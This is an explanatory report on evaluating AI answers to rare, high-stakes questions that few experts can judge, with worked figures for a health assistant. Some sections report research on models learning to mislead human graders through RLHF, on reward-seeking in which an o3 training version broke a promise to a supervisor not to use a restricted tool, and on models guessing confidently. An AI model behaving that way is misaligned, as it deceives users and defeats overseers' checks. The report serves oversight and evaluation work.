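# Overseeing AI answers to rare, high-stakes questions that few people can judge

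## Which questions lack qualified judges

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject. Outside evaluators and the companies that run these models grade samples of the answers to find out how often they are wrong. This is routine for most subjects, but for some questions only a handful of people could say whether an answer is right, and sometimes there is nobody an evaluator could hire. Examples include the dose of a drug for a very rare disease, a proof in a narrow branch of mathematics, and a point of law in a small jurisdiction. Overseeing such answers means finding out how good they are and catching the dangerous ones, with far too few experts to check them all.

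### How evaluators grade answers

To evaluate a model, an evaluator writes questions or draws them from the system's traffic, then has the model's answers graded. A program can check short, fixed answers against an answer key, but longer answers need a human reader. Evaluators often find readers through crowdsourcing platforms. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) describes one, Clickworker, that tests applicants before giving them work. Specialised projects set their own exams. For *SSA-COMET* (2025), a study of how to score translations in African languages, candidates had to grade 22 samples, including two repeats to check whether they scored consistently. The *rater pool* is the group of people an evaluator can in practice get to grade answers.

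Raters often grade answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A rubric for questions about fever in infants might require the answer to give the temperature at which a parent should call a doctor. The rater then needs less medical knowledge, because whoever wrote the rubric has already supplied some of it.

An *AI judge*, a model that grades another model's answers, can take the rater's place. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) describes how the judge receives the question and the answer, often with a reference answer or rubric, and returns a score, label, ranking or written assessment. The method is fast and cheap, and it now dominates the evaluation of many kinds of generated text. Its reputation rests on comparisons with people. In an early English-language test, strong models such as GPT-4 matched human judgements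 more than 80 per cent of the time. Such comparisons are much rarer in other languages. The survey found 650 papers on AI judges in the main archive of computational linguistics, and only 33 of them dealt with several languages or with a language that has few digital resources. It also notes that AI judges are most tempting where expert raters are scarce, which is where an evaluator has the least human grading to test them against.

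Each of these methods depends on a person who can recognise a right answer, whether to write the answer key, decide what the rubric should require, or check the AI judge's scores against human ones before there is reason to trust them. A *qualified judge* is a person who, given reasonable time, could tell a right answer to the query at hand from a plausible wrong one. Most readers would notice an answer about the wrong disease, but far fewer would notice that a fluent, well-organised answer gives the adult dose for a child. Whether someone is qualified depends on the query rather than on their job title. A cardiologist, for example, can judge most questions about heart failure but few about inherited skin disease.

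A *verdict* is a qualified judge's decision on whether an answer is acceptable. Verdicts approximate the *ground truth*, meaning the correct verdict, but they are sometimes wrong, since competent physicians can disagree about the same answer. When the pool contains no qualified judge, the shortage is easy to overlook because raters and the AI judge still score answers, and the averages look like any others.

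### Rare, hard to judge, costly to get wrong

A *tail query* is a query of a kind that makes up a very small share of what a system is asked. The term describes only frequency, not how many people could judge the answer or how much harm a mistake would do. Discussions of "difficult" queries tend to conflate the three. Whether a query is in the tail depends on the system. For example, a question about a Welsh planning appeal is a tail query for a general chatbot but routine for a tool for Welsh planning lawyers.

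It is easy to find questions that are only rare, only high-stakes, or only hard for most people to judge. Chatbots are rarely asked which weekday a date in the 1870s fell on, but anyone with a perpetual calendar can check the answer, and an error would do little harm. Requests to write a child's name in Egyptian hieroglyphs may arrive by the thousand during school terms. Few people can read the result, but an error would at worst spoil a school poster. Parents often ask how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. A wrong answer can damage the child's liver, but any pharmacist could catch the mistake.

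Suppose an infant has one of the rarer urea cycle disorders, inherited conditions in which ammonia builds up in the blood. The infant vomits a dose of the drug that lowers ammonia, and the parent asks an AI system how much to give again. The system may receive that question once a year. A small number of metabolic physicians could judge the answer, and a bad answer could injure the child's brain.

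Rarity, expense and a lack of qualified judges call for different remedies. If questions are merely rare, an evaluator can search for them and give them to ordinary raters. Questions that are expensive to grade but that many people can judge need a bigger grading budget. Neither remedy helps much when few people are qualified to judge the answers. These problems tend to occur together, however. Few physicians become expert in a disease they see once in a career, and researchers publish less about it, so a model also has less to learn from.

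### Three fields short of judges

Rare diseases are the clearest case. Europe counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000, and the United States if it affects fewer than 200,000 people nationwide. More than 7,000 rare diseases together affect an estimated 300 million people. *An Underexplored Frontier* (Zhan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 12 studies of language models that educate rare-disease patients or communicate with them, compared with 201 in an earlier review of patient education in general medicine.

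Most of the twelve studies use the same method. Researchers compile a list of questions, put them to one or more chatbots, and ask clinicians to rate the answers for accuracy and completeness. The lists are often short. One study used ten questions on a rare disease of the arteries, and another used 25 on sarcoma, with three experts rating the answers. A study of 28 rare kidney diseases had 54 experts from 13 countries, but that is still only about two per disease. Nine of the twelve studies used only English, including one on familial Mediterranean fever, which mainly affects speakers of Turkish, Arabic and Hebrew. In the review, ChatGPT's accuracy ranges from roughly 70 to 100 per cent, but newer models have long since replaced the versions tested, and such a wide range from small question sets would show little about any single disease.

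Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, built a benchmark from hospital records in a way that avoided the need for specialists. A language model searched the notes of 1,000 patients from a large research collection for mentions of rare diseases and flagged 223 patients. Four medical students then read each mention in context and judged whether the patient really had a rare disease, as defined by the reference database Orphanet. At least three of the four had to agree, which left 145 patients with 120 different diseases among them.

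The design is sensible because confirming that a physician's note records a rare disease is much easier than diagnosing one, so students could do it. The physicians who wrote the notes had in effect supplied the ground truth. The method depends on those notes, and an assistant's answer to a new question comes with no such record. With 120 diseases in 145 patients, probably no single specialist is qualified to judge more than a fraction of them. The best of the five models tested included the right disease among its ten guesses for about 40 per cent of the recorded diagnoses. All five were open models from 2024 and 2025, so this figure doesn't show how well current systems perform.

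In research mathematics, answers rarely endanger anyone, but few people can judge them. First Proof gives AI systems research problems whose solutions nobody has yet published. For its second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues asked the people who wrote its ten problems to suggest mathematicians who could grade the answers (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They needed "several rounds of invitations" to secure three referees for each problem, thirty in all. Two or three of these referees read each of 39 solutions from four AI systems, and the editors then rated every solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. Referees who were unsure whether a revision was minor or major had to ask themselves whether they would trust a competent colleague to repair the error without anyone reviewing the repair.

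The referees reported that the AI solutions tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the result. A mathematician from a neighbouring field could easily mistake such a proof for a careful one. The referees also disagreed on some solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test set from the same 39 solutions by excluding those and one system's work, which left 16.

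Better models have not removed the need for referees. In the third batch, in October 2026, the best of five systems got nine of ten problems right, but each submission still required two or three referees (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). Software can do part of the checking when a proof is written in a formal language. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a proof that was certified in November 2026 without journal refereeing, after several independently written checkers accepted it.

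Small languages have a milder version of the problem. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) adapts language models to Bashkir, a Turkic language of the southern Urals. Three native speakers rated 100 generated texts for grammar, coherence and correctness of language, and their agreement was acceptable by the usual standard. But each model produced only 9 to 23 of the texts, which is weak evidence for ranking one model above another. Scores from three small AI judges did not correlate significantly with the speakers' ratings for correctness of language.

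### Pools that money can widen and pools it cannot

An overseer may have too few raters because qualified people cost too much or because they do not exist, and needs to know which. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) describes a shortage of the first kind. The researchers recruited bilingual graduates at 14 dollars an hour to mark invented statements in long answers. Most of those who passed the screening test then quit because the task took so much effort. A higher fee or a shorter task might well have kept them.

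Oshiwambo, a group of Bantu languages in Namibia and Angola, is an intermediate case. It has more than a million speakers, but the test of translation quality planned in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) relies on two translators and about 40 volunteers, all already engaged with the project that runs the test. Oshiwambo lacks a pool of trained, independent raters, though money could create one, given time.

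Sometimes spending more money does almost nothing to provide qualified judges. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checked counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a statement about the algebras that mathematicians build from certain infinite groups. Within a day a critic argued that the groups in the construction did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions, and others then disputed the critique. Four weeks later the dispute was unresolved. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report that the formal statement at the centre of the dispute is 223 lines long, which the right person could read in an afternoon. By their account, that person must be a specialist in von Neumann algebras, read the proof language Lean fluently, and be willing to spend days adjudicating another organisation's claim. Very few people meet all three requirements,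 and producing more proofs does not add to their number.

A practical test is how many more qualified judges would come forward if the fee doubled. If several would, the shortage is a budget decision, and someone should take responsibility for it. If none would, the overseer needs a check that doesn't depend on recruiting, or has to decide what the system may say without such a check. Both kinds of shortage occur in rare diseases. Specialists in the more common ones are busy and expensive. For a condition known in a dozen patients worldwide, there may be two or three physicians to ask, and nobody yet knows the answers to some questions, such as how those patients will respond to a new drug.

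The research programme closest to this problem is *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The 2016 definition better fits a hospital with four good specialists and thousands of questions, because the hospital lacks specialists' time rather than their ability. The methods under study use AI to help a weaker supervisor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists among them debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own answer. This work also led to the *AI critique*, a model's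 written account of flaws in an answer, given to a person who then decides. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### A health assistant with four specialists

Suppose a health assistant receives 1,000,000 queries a month, and 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent, concern rare diseases. Its operator has found four specialists who can each give ten hours a month. A specialist takes 15 minutes per case to read the query and the answer, look up anything necessary, and decide. Together, the four can judge 160 cases a month.

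The specialists can give 160 verdicts a month, or one for every 125 of the 20,000 rare-disease queries. If the operator wants two specialists to judge each answer independently, they can cover one answer in 250. Judging every answer once would take 5,000 hours a month, or 500 specialists working 10 hours each, and for many of these diseases the operator could not find them at any fee. Even if each verdict were on a different disease, 160 verdicts would cover about 2 per cent of the 7,000 known rare diseases.

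Some of the 20,000 queries need no specialist. A nurse or a librarian could check the answer when a user asks for the address of a patient organisation or the meaning of a word in a clinic letter. Sorting those queries out first leaves the specialists' hours for questions about doses, interactions and warning signs. The four specialists can review at most 160 answers a month, and the number of qualified reviews may be lower. A neurologist who receives a question about a rare kidney disease can fill in the form but isn't qualified to judge the answer. If one specialist goes on leave, the month's total falls to 120.

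## What models do where no qualified person grades them

The health assistant sends out more than 99 per cent of its rare-disease answers without a specialist grading them. This matters more because models can behave differently on these questions than on the ones people grade. They are trained on less text about rare subjects and often guess when they don't know the answer. Training that rewards the approval of people who cannot judge an answer may also teach a model to give answers that merely sound right. The evidence for this second effect is more disputed than the evidence for guessing, which is fairly strong.

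### Facts that appear once in the training data

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) offers an explanation. It concerns the *base model*, which has learned to predict a large body of text but has not been trained further as an assistant. Learning to predict text well tends to make a model *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain.

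Suppose the training text states many people's birthdays. Famous people's birthdays appear repeatedly, but a fifth of the statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else. By the Good-Turing estimate, about a fifth of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will then give birthdays that are not in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give about a fifth of its probability to such birthdays. The training text doesn't show which of these are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that fifth will go to false birthdays.

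Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They assume that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the base model's error rate then satisfies:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20 per cent and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 19 per cent of the time. With only a million examples,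 they subtract about 12 points, and the minimum falls to about 8 per cent. The bound cannot be raised much, because the researchers also prove that some calibrated models err only slightly more often than s.

Rare diseases fit these assumptions imperfectly. A model can work out some drug doses it has never seen, because a dose depends partly on body weight, kidney function and the chemistry of related drugs, whereas a person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them. Rare facts may also appear in the training text more than once. Kalai and Vempala point out that even uncited papers appear on CVs and in several indexes, so calibration alone does not require a model to invent references. The same applies to a finding from a single case report if reviews and databases have repeated it. The theorem also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text,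 which is unlikely for a health assistant.

Other work makes the effect even harder to quantify. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the 2023 bound, which makes fewer assumptions about the probabilities of unseen facts, becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough. In the experiments of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the effect's size varied so much between models and datasets that the paper draws only qualitative conclusions. The theory is a good reason to expect more errors where facts are seldom written down, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for urea cycle disorders.

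Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, so a finished assistant does not have to hallucinate. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers train base models further partly to reduce false statements, so the question is why finished assistants still guess.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

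Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for models' guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked score this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing, even if they don't intend to.

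They propose telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. If the instructions ask for at least 90 per cent confidence, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing with less confidence lowers the expected score. At a threshold of 50 per cent, a wrong answer loses one point.

Such a penalty works only if the grader recognises mistakes. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, and the model is 10 per cent sure of its answer. If a qualified grader catches every error, guessing has an expected score of −0.8, so the model does better to say "I don't know". If the grader marks half of the wrong answers as correct, the expected score rises to +0.1 and guessing becomes the better choice. Even a well-designed scoring rule can therefore reward guessing on rare questions if the graders are not qualified.

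### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing directly with a test of factual recall, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

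The rates differ widely. In the October 2026 version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent and Gemini 4 Carbon 11 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In September, its predecessor GPT-6 Astra had lowered OpenAI's rate from 92 to 51 per cent, but on an older set of questions, so the 51 and the 59 are not comparable.

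A model can know more than another and still guess more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October version, at 68 per cent. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so about 22 per cent of its answers were wrong. Carbon's figures imply that it got fewer right, about 59 per cent, but only 5 per cent wrong, less than a quarter of Fable 5.1's share.

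Suppose the health assistant's model doesn't know the answer to 6,000 of the 20,000 rare-disease queries it receives each month. It would give 240 wrong answers a month at a rate of 4 per cent, and 3,540 at 59 per cent.

Those figures depend on the rates applying to rare diseases, which the test cannot establish. Its questions cover broad fields such as business, law, health and software, and their answers come from authoritative sources, so somebody could write an answer key. It also tests recall without search, whereas a health assistant may look things up. A model might guess less about a rare disease because the name is unfamiliar, or guess more by giving the treatment for a more common disease that resembles it.

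### Training on approval from people who cannot tell

Developers often improve a model through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, this process can reward answers for looking right even when they are wrong.

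Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small open models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups had relevant experience but little time. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit.

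The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model built for the task and with one built from general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked programs. In all three cases approval rose while correctness barely changed, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers:

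| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, using the full three minutes on the arguments as before and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

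A later check of the code casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model in the question-answering task never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw only its opening. Another language model estimated that the opening didn't contain enough to settle the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. As a result, neither model could learn to prefer correct answers. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the problem disappeared.

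But the critics reran only one of the three settings and had no people judge the results. They attribute the effect entirely to the missing text, but their results do not quite support this. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the newer model or the changed prompts must explain part of the difference.

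In a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate real raters, who have too little time to check a long article. This is not a convincing picture of how leading companies train models, though their paper had presented its methods as standard practice. But it resembles training on rare questions that few people can judge quite well. When a parent asks about a urea cycle disorder, the model may lack the relevant fact, and an ordinary rater cannot check it. If training then rewards the rater's approval, it can only reward how the answer reads.

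The 24-point rise in accepted errors comes from small, old models in an unusual set-up, so it is not a reliable estimate for a current health assistant. Even the critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. Their rerun also suggests that giving both the model and its grader the source material is a practical safeguard.

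### Models that follow the grader

A model could also learn to give its graders what they seem to want, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because such a model gives the same answers as one that serves its users whenever users and graders want the same thing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is influenced more by its grader or by its developer or users. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and the developer or users wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then behaved differently, each in line with what its documents said the grader rewarded, the grader was influencing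 them more than the developer or users were.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its coding task without the tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Later versions also sided with the grader on questions of coding style more than earlier ones did.

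The method passed a reasonable check. The researchers trained three models to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and the measurement identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. But the results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released in that form. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, none of which resembles a medical question.

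The study mainly weakens the inference that a model that behaves well on graded questions will also behave well on rare questions that no qualified person grades. Good behaviour on graded questions could come from a model that aims to be accurate or from one that aims to satisfy its grader. A reward-seeking model would aim for answers that look correct when its grader is easily fooled, and its behaviour on graded questions would be a poor guide to what it does when there is no grader.

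### Whether grading common questions helps with rare ones

Other evidence is more encouraging. An operator can afford to grade thousands of answers about common problems such as fevers and sprained ankles. If what the model learns from those grades carries over to rare ones, the lack of specialists matters less.

Early results were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports experiments with open models of up to 70 billion parameters, on questions ranging from third-grade science to university-level subjects. Models trained on easy questions often did well on hard ones, and some matched models trained on hard questions. The result held for several definitions of "hard". Since training answers for hard questions cost more to collect and contain more mistakes, the paper concludes that training on easy questions can be the better choice even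 when only performance on hard ones matters.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a related case, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model, though not as well as it could when trained on correct answers. A strong model can apparently learn what a task requires without copying all of the weaker model's mistakes.

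Other tests found less carry-over between easy and hard questions. In mathematics, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that models trained only on easy problems did worse on hard ones, and models trained only on hard problems did worse on easy ones. Training on the full range worked best overall. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Training helped less the further the test questions were from the training questions in difficulty, whether they were easier or harder. This held across model families and sizes.

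None of these experiments separates rarity from difficulty. The question about the infant who vomited a dose may be simple for a physician who knows the drug, but a model that never learned the relevant fact cannot work it out by reasoning. Grading answers about paracetamol could teach a model to ask for the child's weight, state its uncertainty and send urgent cases to hospital, but it could not teach the model how quickly the infant absorbs the ammonia-lowering drug. These habits may still carry over to questions about rare drugs, and they might be enough to prevent much of the harm if the system can search.

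The experiments also covered only questions that somebody could grade, because scoring the hard questions required correct answers. The weak teacher in the OpenAI work was a small model, and its mistakes may not resemble those of human raters. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, a strong model can learn that preference as easily as it learns the task.

Suppose the health assistant's operator has qualified people grade 2,000 answers about common illnesses and finds that 3 per cent are wrong. The error rate for rare diseases is probably higher, because the model has seen fewer of the facts, but the operator cannot tell from this research whether it is 4 per cent or 40. To find out, the operator has to use some of the specialists' 160 verdicts on rare-disease answers drawn from real traffic.

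## Measuring how much of the tail an evaluation covers

An error rate from 160 verdicts describes only the kinds of question that the specialists saw. Before relying on it, the operator needs to know how much of the rare-disease traffic those questions represent. To find out, the operator samples real queries, sorts them by topic, and counts how many queries and how many verdicts from qualified judges each topic has. The operator then weights the topics by the harm a wrong answer could do and reports which topics lack verdicts. Deciding what counts as a topic is harder than the arithmetic, because almost any evaluation covers every topic if the topics are broad enough.

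### Sampling real traffic

The sample has to come from questions users ask. Clinicians who write test questions include only the diseases they think of, so their questions can't be used to find the ones they forgot.

OpenAI has tested new models before release by having them answer real messages from ChatGPT users, sampled uniformly at random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In their view, when the sample is representative, coverage depends largely on drawing enough conversations and auditing them well enough to notice failures.

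However, the sample excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with an attached file. If the operator of a health assistant copied these rules, its sample would omit conversations in which parents upload a clinic letter or lab report, and those parents may well ask about rare diseases more often than other users do.

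Rare diseases make up 2 per cent of the health assistant's traffic, so a uniform sample of 100,000 queries contains about 2,000 about them. Nobody will read 100,000 queries, so a model has to pick out the relevant ones, and it will miss some. A query from a parent who describes symptoms without naming a disease is easy to overlook. The model rejects 980,000 queries each month, and even if only 0.5 per cent of those concern rare diseases, the operator has overlooked 4,900. Someone with clinical training could detect this by reading a sample of 1,000 rejected queries, about five of which would concern rare diseases.

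Heavy users can also distort the counts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median participant had 60 conversations, but a quarter had 193 or more. If one parent sends forty messages about a disease, the disease looks like a fairly common topic that month and may vanish from the counts the next. The operator can limit this by sampling at most one query per user on each disease, as long as this is disclosed in the report, because the figures then describe users' concerns rather than messages.

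### Sorting the queries into topics

Most published schemes for sorting chatbot traffic are far too coarse to measure how much of the tail an evaluation covers. *ShareChat* (2025) sorts conversations from five chatbots into seven topics, such as "Writing" and "Seeking Information". OpenAI's scheme has 24 topics, one of which combines health, fitness, beauty and self-care. *Safety Nudges* (2026) added a second round of sorting because those 24 topics don't separate physical from mental health, or legal from financial advice.

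Health researchers have divided the same kind of traffic in other ways. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses twelve categories based on the user's purpose, such as general health information. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses one scheme for general health questions and another for diseases and injuries. For the health assistant, a sensible topic would combine a disease, as listed in Orphanet, with a kind of question, such as dose, interaction or warning sign. Purpose or disease alone is not enough, because a specialist's verdict on a dose for one urea cycle disorder reveals little about a dose for another or about the first one's warning signs. The worked figures below use only the disease, for simplicity.

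An operator can also let software find the topics. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this alongside OpenAI's scheme. They converted each of their 202,590 conversations into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped similar conversations into 500 small clusters per country, and merged these into 36 to 53 topics. This revealed uses that were not visible in the 24 topics, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. But "health and wellness" was still a single cluster in India, with 8 per cent of conversations. The method also left 5 to 9 per cent of conversations without a topic, typically because they were very short, off-topic, or mixed several languages or code. When calculating coverage, the operator should count these conversations as uncovered, since unusual queries are likely to be among them.

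Privacy protection can remove the tail altogether. Several companies study their traffic with tools that hide individual conversations. Some of these tools guarantee *differential privacy*, which means their output would be almost equally likely if any one record were missing. To achieve this, a tool adds random noise to the number of records in each category and drops categories whose noisy count falls below a threshold. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIP* that this can miss categories with few records. In their formula, noise with a standard deviation of 10 and a permitted failure probability of one in a million give a threshold of just under 50 records. To compensate, they have a model propose further categories from its general knowledge, but a model is less likely to propose diseases it knows little about.

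The health assistant's operator can avoid most of this problem because the calculation below uses only the number of topics that occur once, twice and so on, not their names. Adding or removing one query changes each number by at most one, so the operator can count inside the protected system and add noise only to the totals. Adding noise of 10 to a total of 500 topics would move the resulting estimate by half a percentage point.

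### Estimating the share of topics never seen

Suppose the operator has sorted 2,000 rare-disease queries into topics, one per disease. In this sample, 500 topics occur once, 180 twice, 100 three times, and the rest more often. The *unseen mass* is the share of future queries whose topics don't appear in the sample. The operator can estimate it from the topics that occur only once.

If we remove a random query from the sample and treat it as if it had just arrived, its topic is new to the remaining queries only if that topic occurred exactly once in the full sample. The probability of this is f(1)/n, where f(1) is the number of topics that occur once and n is the sample size. Here f(1)/n is 500/2,000, so about 25 per cent of future queries will concern a topic the sample missed. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which also underlies the argument about birthdays and hallucination.

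A topic that makes up a share p of the traffic is absent from n random queries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected unseen mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all topics. The same topic occurs exactly once in n + 1 queries with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all topics and dividing by n + 1 gives the same sum. This equality, which *Forking* (2026) sets out, holds exactly on average. The operator divides by n instead, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n, or 0.05 percentage points here.

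The argument extends to topics that are rare but not absent. The query taken out belongs to a topic with r other examples if that topic occurs r + 1 times in the full sample. There are f(r + 1) such topics with r + 1 queries each, so topics seen r times make up an estimated share of

(r + 1) f(r + 1) / n

of future traffic. For topics seen once this gives 2 × 180/2,000, or 18 per cent, and for topics seen twice 3 × 100/2,000, or 15 per cent. Together with the unseen mass, 58 per cent of traffic falls in topics with fewer than three examples.

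| Times the topic occurs in the sample | Share of sampled queries | Estimated share of future traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 25% |
| Once | 25% | 18% |
| Twice | 18% | 15% |
| Three times or more | 57% | 42% |

Observed frequencies make rare topics look better represented than they are. They put 43 per cent of traffic in topics with fewer than three examples, 15 points below the Good-Turing figure, because they give no weight to topics outside the sample. Good-Turing's advantage over observed frequencies is greatest for rare items, as I. J. Good noted when he published the method in 1953 and as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) repeats. For common topics, Good-Turing can fail badly. If three topics occur 17 times each and none occurs 18 times, the formula assigns those three no traffic, and the observed frequency is more accurate.

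Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but that Good later forgot the details.

Chang and colleagues compare several ways to calculate the margin of error. A common one for the unseen mass, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1.96 × √(f(1) + 2f(2))/n. With 500 topics seen once and 180 seen twice, this is about 2.9 percentage points, which gives a range of 22 to 28 per cent. This approximation relies on a large sample. Kalai and colleagues quote a bound that holds for any distribution of traffic among topics. Under that bound, the error at this sample size could be about 11 points either way, so an operator who needs a guarantee can promise only that the unseen mass lies between 14 and 36 per cent.

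Both margins assume that the operator fixed the sample size in advance. An operator who recalculates after every hundred queries and stops when the figure looks low enough will too often stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The paper applies the bound to new kinds of failure rather than new topics. In tests on a collection of about 5,000 coding sessions with 538 kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that fewer than one session in ten would show a new kind of failure.

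### Counting verdicts

A topic can occur often in the sample without a specialist ever judging an answer about it. *Judged coverage* is the share of traffic in topics with at least a set number of verdicts from qualified judges. With a minimum of three verdicts per topic, the health assistant's 160 monthly verdicts can cover at most 53 topics. If those topics account for 35 per cent of the rare-disease traffic, the other 65 per cent, about 13,000 queries a month, is in topics with too few verdicts.

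If specialists return 20 of the 160 cases because the disease is outside their field, the remaining 140 verdicts can cover at most 46 topics. A verdict log should therefore record who judged each answer and whether they considered themselves qualified to do so.

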